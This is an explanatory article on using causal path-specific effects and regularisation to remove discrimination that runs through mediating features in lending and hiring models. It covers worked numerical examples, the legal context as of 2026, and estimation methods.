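# Regularising machine-learning models to remove discrimination that runs through mediating features

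## What does it mean to discriminate through a mediating feature?

A machine-learning model that helps make decisions about people, such as those on loans, job applications or parole, is a formula that software fits to records of past cases. It takes a person's features as inputs and returns a prediction, such as the probability that the person will repay a loan. Under anti-discrimination law, such decisions should not improperly depend on certain characteristics, including sex, race and age. These are called protected attributes (A). A protected attribute can affect a prediction directly, as an input, and indirectly, by influencing another input. For example, a person's sex influences which occupation they enter, and a lender's model may then score people by occupation. Occupation here is a mediator (M), a feature that the protected attribute influences and that in turn influences the outcome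 or the prediction.

When a trait such as sex influences a decision through a mediating feature, discrimination is the part of that influence that the decision should not contain. Since about 2017, researchers in fair machine learning have developed ways to remove it during training, often through regularisation, which here means adding a term for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises. The methods rest on causal inference, the study of how changing one variable would affect another, because a correlation between sex and score does not show which route produced it.

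### A loan model and its paths

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applicants. Sex influences occupation and savings, and both influence the score. Occupation also influences savings, since some jobs pay better than others. A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The bank's graph contains the arrows sex → occupation, sex → savings, occupation → savings, occupation → score and savings → score. If the model also uses sex as an input, the graph has one more arrow, sex → score.

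That last arrow is the direct path, and the direct effect is the part of the attribute's influence that passes through none of the mediators in the graph. The influence that passes through occupation, savings, or both in turn makes up the mediated effect, which many papers call the indirect effect. A path-specific effect is the change in an outcome or prediction when a change in the protected attribute is passed along chosen paths only. For example, the bank could ask how sex affects the score through savings alone. It can then sort the paths into blocked paths, whose influence on the prediction must be removed, and allowed paths, whose influence may stay.

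Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, draw a graph of this kind for lending, with race as the protected attribute. Race influences the applicant's zip code and income, and both influence the loan decision. They block the path through zip code, because refusing loans by neighbourhood is the old practice of redlining. They allow the path through income, on the ground that a lender may reasonably turn down an applicant who earns little. Such choices are legal and moral judgements, and people contest them.

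Whether a protected attribute's influence counts as direct or mediated depends on how detailed the causal graph is. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) starts with a graph in which the protected attribute points directly to loan default. It then adds a variable for whether the person has a job, which depends on the person's qualifications and on whether the employer is prejudiced, so the same influence now runs through a mediator.

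Sex and score can also be correlated when neither influences the other. Suppose the bank advertised mostly to men until 2010 and to everyone afterwards. The year a customer joined then influences both the chance that the customer is a man and the length of the credit history, and a longer history raises the score. Year of joining is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that can make one appear to influence the other. The bank's male customers would have higher average scores even if sex influenced nothing. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, call this component the spurious effect and measure it separately from the direct and indirect effects.

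### Why leaving sex out is not enough

Deleting sex from the inputs, a policy called fairness through unawareness, removes only the arrow sex → score. Women and men still differ in occupation and savings, and the model still uses both to compute the score. Pearl pointed out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) that if the law forbids employers to ask about gender, and they have no other indication of it, any remaining hiring preference is the indirect effect.

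The condition about other indications seldom holds for a model with many inputs. A proxy is a feature that carries information about the protected attribute and can stand in for it in a model. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of names on a résumé, which can reveal gender on their own, and browsing history, which can reveal it in combination. For lending, Sharma (2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*.

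Suppose, leaving occupation aside, that a bank trains a model on scores that loan officers gave in the past. Men have 4,000 more in savings than women on average. The officers gave 5 points for each 1,000 of savings and gave men another 10 points simply for being men, so the average man scored 10 + 4 × 5 = 30 points more than the average woman. If the bank deletes sex and refits the model on savings alone, each 1,000 becomes worth more than 5 points, because savings also predict sex. If half the applicants are men and savings within each sex have a standard deviation of about 2,450, each 1,000 is worth 6 points and the gap is 24. Removing only the 10 points for being male would have left a gap of 20, so four of those points have come back through savings.

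Leaving the protected attribute out of a model can even create a disparity where none existed. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from whether a car is red. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that looks only at colour overcharges them. Adding race to the model lets the insurer subtract the part of the colour preference that race explains, and what remains indicates aggression. Kusner and colleagues show that, in a linear model, predicting from colour and race together amounts to predicting from aggressiveness.

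Dropping the attribute also makes the model much less accurate when the attribute is highly predictive of the outcome, as Nabi and Shpitser (2017) note in *Fair Inference On Outcomes*. The bank may lose that accuracy without getting rid of the discrimination.

### Why equal averages remove too much

One could instead require the same average score for men and women. The parity gap is the difference between two groups in average score or in rate of favourable decisions, and statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires it to be zero. To comply, the bank has to make the direct effect, all the mediated effects and the contribution of common causes sum to zero, regardless of which of them are considered unfair.

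Graduate admissions at Berkeley are the standard case against treating all influence of a protected attribute as unfair. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied more often to the competitive departments, and within departments they did slightly better than men (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017, *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*). *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) holds that gender's influence through department choice is not unfair. It objects to methods that remove every trace of the attribute, because they assume that all of its influence is unfair. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar difficulty about scores that predict reoffending. The number of prior offences is related to age and race, so a score can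 be independent of age and race only if it ignores prior offences.

In an example from Nabi and Shpitser, gender influences a fire department's hiring through two mediators, the number of children an applicant has and the applicant's performance on a test of physical strength. They would block the path through children and allow the path through strength. Deleting gender from the inputs leaves both paths open, while requiring equal hiring rates for men and women would cancel the influence of both.

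Equal averages don't rule out discrimination either. If the bank's model took 10 points from women directly and returned 10 through occupation, the parity gap would be zero but the direct effect would remain. A prediction can also depend statistically on the attribute when no causal path leads from one to the other, as happens at the bank because of the year of joining. Kilbertus and colleagues proved more generally that two different causal graphs can generate exactly the same data, with objectionable influence in only one of them, so no criterion that uses the data alone can always tell them apart, and somebody has to supply the graph.

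### Interventions and counterfactuals

Researchers turn the graph into equations to state what a score would be with one path closed. A structural causal model gives each variable an equation that computes it from its direct causes and from background factors outside the graph. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value. For example, the analyst sets sex to "man", regardless of its usual causes, and leaves the other equations unchanged. A counterfactual is the result of an intervention for one particular case with its background factors held fixed, such as the savings that this applicant would have had as a man.

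In the savings example, suppose women hold 5,000 on average and men 9,000. A woman applies with 7,000, which is 2,000 above the average for her sex because of her background factors. If she were a man and those factors still added 2,000, she would have 11,000. If the officers' scoring rule used 11,000 but still listed her as a woman, her score would rise by 20 points, which is the effect through savings. If it listed her as a man with her actual 7,000, her score would rise by 10 points, which is the direct effect.

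Nobody can assign sex or race to a person at will, and Nabi and Shpitser regard contrasts between different values of such an attribute as meaningless where it cannot be manipulated even in principle. For those cases they use another interpretation, in which the analyst leaves the attribute unchanged and draws the mediator from its distribution in the other group. The formulas for computing the effect from data are the same under both interpretations.

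### The training objective

Training means choosing the numbers inside the model's formula so as to minimise a training loss, a measure of how far the predictions fall from the recorded outcomes; the squared error is a common choice. A penalty is a further term, which grows with unfairness. In general form the objective is

minimise over f: average of L(Y, f(X)) + λ · U(f)

where f is the model, X its inputs, Y the recorded outcome, L the prediction loss and U(f) the measure of unfairness. The penalty weight λ sets how heavily unfairness counts. At λ = 0 the result is the ordinary model, and as λ grows the fitted model becomes less unfair by the chosen measure and usually less accurate. Much depends on what stands behind U. With the squared parity gap in that place, training pushes towards equal averages. With the square of a path-specific effect, it penalises only the influence along the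 blocked paths.

Instead of penalising the mediated effect, the bank might constrain it, minimising the loss on condition that the effect lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Nabi and Shpitser use a constraint of this kind. They fit the model that makes the observed records most probable among those whose effect along the blocked paths stays within a lower and an upper bound. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, later derived explicit solutions to such problems, which adjust the unconstrained model. Plečko and Bareinboim write the task both as a constraint and as a penalty. They warn that if λ is too small, the effects may exceed their targets on new data, and that if it is too large, the predictions may become poor.

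### Effect on the label, effect on the prediction

The word "outcome" can refer to Y, the label in the records, such as whether a past customer defaulted, or to f(X), the model's prediction, often written Ŷ. The objective treats the two separately. The protected attribute can influence each by different paths and to different degrees, so Edström and colleagues write one structural causal model for the process that generated the data and another for the prediction algorithm. Kilbertus and colleagues draw the prediction as a node with arrows coming in from its inputs and none going out. Training chooses only that node's equation and doesn't change the equations by which sex influences occupation or losing a job leads to default.

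Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) make this point about lending in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*. Race may be a cause of default because the world has treated people unfairly, but the lender can still build a prediction that race does not influence. They concede that this addresses the injustice only indirectly, in the hope that fairer predictions will reduce it in the long run, and they turn to direct interventions such as allocating teaching resources among New York City schools.

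An attribute can affect the prediction without affecting the label, or affect the label without affecting the prediction. In the red-car example, race has no effect on accidents, yet it influences a premium that the insurer computes from colour alone. If a bank blocks the path through savings, sex may still influence repayment through savings, but the score no longer reflects that influence and will tend to predict repayment less well. On allowed paths, Plečko and Bareinboim require the attribute's effect on the prediction to equal its effect on the label, so that the model does not amplify a difference that it may legitimately pass on.

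That measure is only as reliable as the records. Nabi and Shpitser point out that studies of reoffending in the United States usually count a new arrest as reoffending, although police arrest members of some minorities disproportionately. A model that perfectly matches such labels reproduces the pattern of arrests. Before any training, Zhang and colleagues alter the distribution of recorded decisions until the blocked effects fall below a threshold. They then generate a new dataset for the model to learn from, but the original records remain unchanged.

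### From Pearl's definition to fair learning

Direct effects were comparatively easy to define by holding the mediators fixed and varying the attribute. Indirect effects were harder, because no variable can be held constant to remove the direct effect. Pearl solved this in 2001 by keeping the attribute at its original value and giving the mediator the value it would have taken if the attribute had changed, as in the savings calculation above. He extended the idea to any chosen set of paths, deactivating the rest, and used sex discrimination in hiring as one of his main examples.

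Researchers in fair machine learning took this up in 2017. Zhang and colleagues modelled direct and indirect discrimination as path-specific effects. Kilbertus and colleagues let the designer mark "resolving variables", mediators whose influence people accept as non-discriminatory. Counterfactual fairness, the criterion of Kusner and colleagues, is stricter in its basic form. It requires a person's prediction to have the same distribution in a world where that person's protected attribute is different. A model meets this criterion if it uses only variables that the attribute does not cause, as the survey *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) also notes. Nabi and Shpitser limited a chosen path-specific effect while fitting the model.

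Chiappa and Gillam disliked that last step because predicting under such a limit meant averaging over the affected mediators, which discards what they reveal about the individual. They proposed correcting the mediators instead, for example by removing the part of a person's savings that is due to sex and keeping the rest. Researchers who worked with the definition soon saw little need to defend it. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) adopts the view that unfairness is the presence of impermissible path-specific effects, leaves the choice of which effects are impermissible to context and ethical judgement, and assumes that the data suffice to compute them.

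## Which mediators should be blocked, and who decides?

A training method enforces a list of blocked and allowed paths. Somebody has to supply that list, because no method discovers which paths are unfair. Researchers have proposed four main rules for drawing it up, and these can lead to quite different models for the same bank.

### Four rules for the list

The simplest rule is to block every path, which is effectively what counterfactual fairness requires in the basic form that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. In the savings example, the bank would have to remove the whole 30-point gap between men and women, including the 20 points that come through savings. This rule avoids arguments over individual mediators and also covers earlier unfairness, such as low pay that kept women's savings down. But it makes no exception for a feature that the bank has good reason to use.

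Kilbertus and colleagues allow exceptions and offer two criteria with opposite defaults. Under the resolving-variable criterion, a path from the attribute to the prediction is discriminatory unless it passes through a variable that the designer has marked as resolving. If the bank marks savings as resolving, only the 10 direct points must be removed. Under the proxy criterion, a path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable marked as a proxy, in which case setting the proxy to another value must not change the prediction. The default matters most for features that nobody has thought about. A lender with 500 inputs may examine a few dozen closely, and the default of its chosen criterion then applies to the rest.

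Nabi and Shpitser offer no general test for which paths are inadmissible. They call the choice "problem-dependent", so each application needs its own argument. An employer could therefore treat the same mediator differently in two settings, for example by counting physical strength for firefighters but not for clerks.

Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization*, sort features instead of paths. They work at the credit-reporting company Experian. They admit a feature as "fair" if it meets three conditions:

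1. Nobody measured it before the protected attribute.
2. It does not directly measure a discriminatory attribute, alone or in combination with other features.
3. It is relevant to the problem at hand.

For a financial decision with race as the protected attribute, they would typically admit income, but not the applicant's blood pressure or mother's race. Training then removes only the direct effect. They also call their criterion counterfactual fairness, although Kusner and colleagues' criterion of that name blocks every path, not just the direct one.

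Sorting features is another way of sorting paths. Di Stefano and colleagues point out that the direct effect absorbs any influence that runs through a variable left out of training. The direct effect is 10 points if the bank admits savings but 30 if it rejects them, and training then has to remove all 30. Which features the bank admits therefore depends on what "relevant" means. If it means "predictive", many features qualify, perhaps including the zip codes behind redlining. If it means "a proper ground for this decision", the bank is making the same contested judgement that Nabi and Shpitser call for, but about each feature rather than each path.

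### Physical strength in hiring

Nabi and Shpitser allow the fire department's strength test because they think the job reasonably requires strength and fitness, but the three conditions of Di Stefano and colleagues may rule it out. The test comes after sex in time and is relevant to the job, but it may fail the second condition because strength, height and weight together reveal most people's sex. If that counts as measuring sex "in combination", the department must leave out at least one of the three. If it leaves out strength, sex's influence through strength becomes part of the direct effect, which training removes. If only an explicit record of sex counts, both rules allow the test.

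Suppose a job requires lifting 55 kilograms, and women applicants can lift 45 on average and men 65, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. In a simple additive model, blocking every path means rating people by how far they are above or below the average for their sex. A woman who lifts 50 then outranks a man who lifts 65, though only he can do the job. Allowing the path through strength means rating people by how much they can lift, and about 16% of the women and 84% of the men can lift 55.

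Suppose the department instead sets the pass mark at 65, out of habit. About 2% of women and 50% of men pass, so the ratio of men's to women's pass rates rises from about 5 to 22. The path still runs from gender through the strength test to hiring, so a list that allows this path also allows the inflated pass mark. To block only the excess, the analyst would have to split the mediator into the strength the job needs and whatever else the test requires.

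A list of mediators to block may not be enough either. In Nabi and Shpitser's graph, the number of children also influences strength, so one path runs from gender through children and strength to the hiring decision. That path includes one mediator they would block and one they would allow, so someone has to decide separately whether to block it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a policy neutral on its face disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer required a high-school diploma and test scores that it had not shown to be related to the work.

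The justification is usually called business necessity. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, long contained a version for lenders called the "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, summarises the old wording in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under that wording, a practice with a disproportionate impact might be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably achieve as well. The fire department's pass mark of 65 would fail this test because a pass mark of 55 serves the purpose. Plečko and Bareinboim write that the plaintiff has to demonstrate business necessity, but under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the employment statute they discuss, the employer carries that burden. The plaintiff may then answer with a less discriminatory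 alternative.

There is some basis for mapping these doctrines onto the graph, with treatment as the direct effect, impact as the mediated effect and business necessity as the reason for allowing a path. Nabi and Shpitser start from the legal question of whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. They formalise this as the direct effect, in which race changes but the mediators behave as if it had not. Plečko and Bareinboim likewise treat the natural direct effect as a measure of direct discrimination.

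Direct and indirect effects correspond only loosely to disparate treatment and disparate impact. A lender that picks zip codes to keep out Black applicants commits disparate treatment, even though race affects the decision only through another feature. The CFPB's 2026 rule keeps such intentional proxies unlawful. A direct effect, meanwhile, may be lawful: the same rule's commentary lets a credit-scoring system use age as a predictive factor, as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. A lender could also make apparent disparate treatment look like disparate impact by adding a mediating variable to the causal graph.

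Disparate impact also covers influence that is not causal. A plaintiff could point to the disparity from the year customers joined the bank, even though sex had no effect on the score. Zip code may be another source of such disparity. Zhang and colleagues draw it as a mediator of race, but Plečko and Bareinboim give it as an example of a confounder. If it is a confounder, a bank could remove every direct and indirect effect of race and still practise redlining, unless it also removed the spurious effect.

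Business necessity, too, is hard to express as a list of allowed paths. A court compares a practice with its alternatives and asks what the business would lose by switching. The designer of a fair model usually labels a path as allowed or blocked before knowing what that loss would be. According to Plečko and Bareinboim, some European Court of Justice rulings have accepted a sufficient loss of accuracy as part of the justification for a practice. This suggests that the designer may need to revisit the list after training.

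### The law as of December 2026

Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, made it US federal policy to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That November, the CFPB proposed a matching change to Regulation B and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It finalised the change unaltered on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test.

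The CFPB argues mainly from the text of the credit statute, in which it finds no wording comparable to the Fair Housing Act's. That Act forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that these words refer to consequences as well as motives. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that named *Griggs* as a guide to applying the credit statute, and to decades of agency practice. Two federal appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under the statute, though the CFPB considers their reasoning thin. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the statute allows such claims.

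The change makes a large difference to which paths a lender must block. On the CFPB's reading, the Act requires a lender to keep race and sex from influencing a decision directly, or through features chosen to give them that influence. It does not require the lender to block the influence of sex through occupation or savings, even if that influence is large and the business reason for using those features is weak.

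That reading does not settle the matter for every lender, because mortgage lenders remain subject to the Fair Housing Act and some states, including New Jersey, have their own rules. The mortgage industry complains that New Jersey's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The federal rule is also being challenged. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in October 2026, according to their counsel, the National Consumer Law Center (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360 reports that this was the second such suit (*CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). A national lender may therefore have to defend its use of a mediator under one statute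 but not another.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data governance and human oversight, and were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 without changing their substance. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The data-governance duty, as published in 2024, requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It does not list the mediators that a credit model may use, so a lender has to turn to European equality law, which separates direct from indirect discrimination and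 lets a defendant justify the indirect kind by a legitimate aim and proportionate means.

### Using the attribute to remove its influence

A method that removes the influence of race needs data on people's race, at least during training. Di Stefano and colleagues use the attribute only to compute the penalty, and the finished model scores applicants without it. Other methods need the attribute for every decision. Nabi and Shpitser predict from the protected attribute and baseline characteristics, so the fire department in their example would have to enter each applicant's gender. Plečko and Bareinboim's fair predictor also takes the attribute as an input. A US lender would have difficulty using such a model with race or sex, because under the commentary to Regulation B, age is the only protected characteristic that may be a variable in a credit-scoring system.

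A penalty applied only in training keeps race out of the finished model's variables, but the lender may not have the race data needed to apply it. The regulation limits what creditors may ask applicants, and some of the information they may collect can be used only to test their own compliance. Many lenders therefore estimate race or sex from names and addresses. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that this was still allowed for checking compliance, but the agency declined to add guidance.

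The purpose of the penalty could also raise legal problems. The CFPB argues that disparate-impact liability raises constitutional concerns because it can push creditors to balance outcomes by race. A critic could raise the same concern about a lender that sets the penalty weight λ to change how scores differ between groups. This objection applies most clearly to a penalty on the parity gap. A penalty on the direct effect is much easier to defend, since it stops the model from reconstructing race and treating otherwise similar applicants differently. A penalty on the path through savings falls between the two. The finished model applies one formula to everyone, but the lender has reduced the weight on savings because savings transmit the influence of sex. It is uncertain how a court would view that.

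In Europe, organisations may process data on racial and ethnic origin only on narrow grounds, because it is a special category of personal data. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added a ground that lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Sex and age are not special categories, so a bank can more easily use them in a regularisation penalty.

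### Are race and sex causes with separable effects?

All four rules assume that sex or race is separate from its effects, so that an analyst can block one path and leave the others unchanged. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), arguing that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. Being a woman in a given society partly means facing certain expectations about work, pay and children. If the analyst treats all of these as separate variables, the variable labelled "sex" represents only a bodily feature with no social meaning. Treating someone badly because of that feature would be arbitrary, but it would lack what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

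The fire department's graph has a single variable for number of children, which treats having three children as the same fact about a mother and a father. An employer who turns down mothers and hires fathers is reacting to what motherhood means to him, and neither the arrow from gender nor the arrow from children captures that alone. An analyst can add an interaction between the two variables, but then has to decide which path it belongs to. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold that no fact about the world settles this, because gender and motherhood were never separate causes.

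Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart make a related point in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). A claim about what would have happened if a person had been of another race needs an account of what race is, and they argue that social categories often can't be manipulated in the way such claims require. For example, how much a particular woman would have saved as a man depends on whether she had been male from birth, since her first job or only on the day she applied. The structural equations give a single figure only because someone has already chosen one of these cases.

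One reply is to use Nabi and Shpitser's other interpretation, which leaves everyone's race and sex as they are and changes only the distribution of the mediator. This gives the question about savings a definite meaning. It does not fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because a critic who regards living in a segregated neighbourhood as part of what race is will say that changing the neighbourhood changes race too.

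Another reply is that researchers can manipulate what the decision-maker perceives. For example, they can randomly assign names that suggest different races to otherwise identical résumés, and Nabi and Shpitser accept that manipulation is possible in this case. It is even easier with a trained model, because an analyst can change the recorded sex in the input and recompute the score. Such tests can establish direct effects on a prediction fairly reliably, at least as facts about the model, but not mediated effects, because changing a résumé or an input doesn't show how thirty years of being treated as a woman affected someone's savings.

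The objection is strongest against the idea that a causal graph can reveal which influences are discriminatory. It is weaker against a modest use of the graph, in which a lender records that it will not let the difference between men's and women's savings affect its lending decisions and then trains the model accordingly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want an open moral argument about what a group's social position consists of and which practices wrongly exploit it, and a lender that has to justify its list of blocked paths needs that argument anyway.

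## How is the effect through a chosen mediator measured?

A bank that has listed its blocked paths still has to measure the influence that runs along them. To do so, it compares scores that the same applicant can't both receive, such as a woman's actual score and the score she would get with the savings she would have had as a man. Researchers write such comparisons using nested counterfactuals. Let A be the protected attribute, coded 0 or 1, and let M(a) be the value the mediator would take if A were a. Then Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome if the attribute were 1 but the mediator had the value it would take if the attribute were 0. When the outcome is a model's score, Y(a, m) is f(a, m), the score the model computes from those inputs.

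### Direct, mediated and controlled effects

Pearl distinguishes three effects of changing A from 0 to 1. E stands for the average over the population.

- The natural direct effect is E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]. It is the average change in the outcome if everyone's attribute changed but everyone kept the mediator value they would have had at A = 0.
- The natural indirect effect, here the mediated effect, is E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]. It is the average change if everyone's attribute stayed at 0 but their mediator took the value it would have had at A = 1.
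- The controlled direct effect is E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]. It is the average change if the attribute changed while everyone's mediator had the same fixed value m.

Suppose a lender codes men as 0 and women as 1, and the mediator is whether the applicant has a stable job. Of the men, 70% have one, and of the women, 40%. The model gives men 0.8 with a stable job and 0.4 without, and gives women 0.7 and 0.3. No common cause links sex to jobs or scores. The average score then depends on which sex the model sees and whose jobs the applicants have:

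| Sex the model sees | Men's jobs | Women's jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Man (A = 0) | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Woman (A = 1) | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The lender observes only two averages, 0.68 for men and 0.46 for women, which give a parity gap of −0.22. Changing the sex but not the jobs lowers the average from 0.68 to 0.58, so the direct effect is −0.10. Changing the jobs but not the sex lowers the average from 0.68 to 0.56, so the mediated effect is −0.12. The controlled direct effect is also −0.10, with or without a stable job. All of these are averages, so gains for some people can cancel losses for others.

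The direct and mediated effects add up to the gap here because a stable job adds 0.4 to the score for both men and women. Suppose the model gave women with stable jobs 0.6 instead of 0.7. The gap would be −0.26, but the direct effect would be −0.17 and the mediated effect still −0.12, which sum to −0.29. The sum no longer matches the gap because the mediated effect is calculated from men's scores, where a stable job adds 0.4, while a stable job now adds only 0.3 to a woman's score. Pearl's general rule is that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the mediated effect of the reverse change, from A = 1 to A = 0. That reverse effect is 0.09 here, so the total effect is −0.17 − 0.09 = −0.26.

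There is no controlled version of the mediated effect. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) shows that subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect can leave a nonzero remainder even when nothing is mediated. In the modified example, suppose that 70% of women also had stable jobs and that sex had no influence on anyone's job. The total effect would be −0.17 and the controlled direct effect for people with stable jobs would be −0.20, leaving a remainder of 0.03.

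Papers differ in the sign and reference group they use for the indirect effect. Miles, like Nabi and Shpitser, defines it as E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))], which always adds to the direct effect to give the total effect and would be −0.09 in the modified example. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, follow Pearl and measure how being female rather than male affects the probability of a low income, so a positive number means a disadvantage for women. In one analysis of census data, they report a direct effect of −0.0051, a mediated effect of −0.0104 and a total effect of +0.0053. The mediated effect is for the reverse change, so it has to be subtracted from the direct effect to get the total.

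### Two mediators, one of them blocked

Suppose the lender's model also uses savings, W, and the lender allows the path through them. High savings add 0.2 to anyone's score, and 60% of men and 30% of women have them. For now, jobs and savings do not influence each other. To measure the blocked influence, the lender gives an input its A = 1 value only if it lies on a blocked path:

| Paths changed to A = 1 | Sex | Job | Savings | Average score |
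|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | M(0) | W(0) | 0.80 |
| Job path only | 0 | M(1) | W(0) | 0.68 |
| Direct and job paths | 1 | M(1) | W(0) | 0.58 |
| All | 1 | M(1) | W(1) | 0.52 |

If the lender blocks only the job path, the effect to remove is −0.12. If it also blocks the direct path, the effect to remove is −0.22, and the remaining −0.06 of the new −0.28 parity gap may stay.

*Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues, 2021) applies the same rule to a hiring example much like the fire department's, but codes women as 0 and men as 1. It blocks the direct path and the path through number of children, D, but not the path through strength, M. It compares f(1, Q, D(1), M(0)) with f(0, Q, D(0), M(0)), where Q is qualifications. Gender and number of children take their A = 1 values in the first term and their A = 0 values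 in the second, while strength keeps its A = 0 value in both.

### Three ways to estimate the effect

Analysts cannot observe an average such as E[f(1, M(0))] (0.58 in the first job example) in any group of applicants, but they have three main ways to recover it. Below, C stands for recorded background characteristics that the attribute does not influence.

**Plug-in averaging** replaces each unknown part of the definition with an estimate:

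1. Fit a model of how the mediator is distributed for each value of A and C.
2. For each applicant, compute the score with A = 1 at every possible mediator value, and average these scores using the mediator's probabilities for A = 0.
3. Average the results over all applicants.

As a formula, the estimate is

Σ_c Σ_m f(1, m, c) · P(m | A = 0, c) · P(c).

With no background characteristics, this is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the outcome is a recorded label instead of a score, the analyst also has to fit a regression to replace f. For a continuous mediator, Nabi and Shpitser replace the sum over m with an integral or random samples. The weakness of this approach is that any error in the mediator model directly affects the result.

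**Inverse probability weighting** reweights the women so that their mix of jobs matches the men's. Stable jobs are 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as common among men, so each woman with a stable job gets a weight of 1.75. Each woman without one gets 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The weighted average of the women's actual scores is 0.4 × 1.75 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Chikahara and colleagues use this method in their hiring example. A person with A = 0 gets the weight

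w = 1 / P(A=0 | q)

and a person with A = 1 gets

w′ = [P(A=1 | q, d) · P(A=0 | q, d, m)] / [P(A=1 | q) · P(A=0 | q, d) · P(A=1 | q, d, m)].

The method multiplies each person's predicted probability of a favourable decision by the weight, sums the products within each group, and divides each sum by the total number of people in both groups. The estimated effect is the difference between the two results.

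By Bayes' theorem, the second weight equals 1/P(A=1 | q) times P(m | A=0, q, d)/P(m | A=1, q, d). The first factor makes the men's qualifications match those of all applicants. The second factor gives more weight to men whose strength is more common among women than among men with the same qualifications and number of children. Chikahara and colleagues use the original, longer form because it needs only models that predict gender from the other features, which are usually easier to fit than a model of how strength is distributed. They fit these models before training the classifier. The estimates become unstable when a denominator is close to zero, because a few people then get very large weights.

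**Doubly robust estimation** combines the two approaches. Let η(C) be the plug-in estimate for people with characteristics C. For a model's score, the estimate is the average over all applicants of

η(C) + [1(A=0) / P(A=0 | C)] · [f(1, M, C) − η(C)],

where 1(A=0) is 1 for people with A = 0 and 0 for everyone else. The second term checks the plug-in estimate against the men's actual jobs. Suppose the lender's mediator model wrongly put the share of men with stable jobs at 60%. The plug-in estimate would be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. But if the lender takes the male applicants, changes their recorded sex to "woman" and recomputes their scores, the average is 0.58. The correction adds the missing 0.04.

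This estimate is accurate in large samples if either the mediator model or the attribute model is correct. For a recorded label, Nabi and Shpitser use a longer version that also corrects the outcome regression and works if any two of the three models are correct.

Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, extend the method to measure the effect through one of two mediators. They study whether pulse oximeters, which tend to overestimate blood oxygen in dark-skinned patients, cause racial differences in ventilation. Their estimator uses three regressions, each after the first fitted to the predictions of the one before, and a weight to correct each. They split the data into parts, compute the estimate on each part using models fitted to the others, and average the results. They also divide each set of weights by its mean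 to reduce the influence of a few large weights. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the regressions and the weights, so moderately accurate regressions and weights can give a quite accurate estimate of the effect.

### When the data suffice

Identification means showing that a causal quantity can be computed from observed data under stated assumptions. Miles lists the usual assumptions for natural effects with a single mediator:

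1. Once C is taken into account, no unmeasured common cause links the attribute to the outcome.
2. None links the attribute to the mediator.
3. None links the mediator to the outcome among people with the same attribute.
4. Among people with the same C, the outcome a person would have with A = 1 and a given mediator value is independent of the mediator value that person would have with A = 0. This is called cross-world independence.
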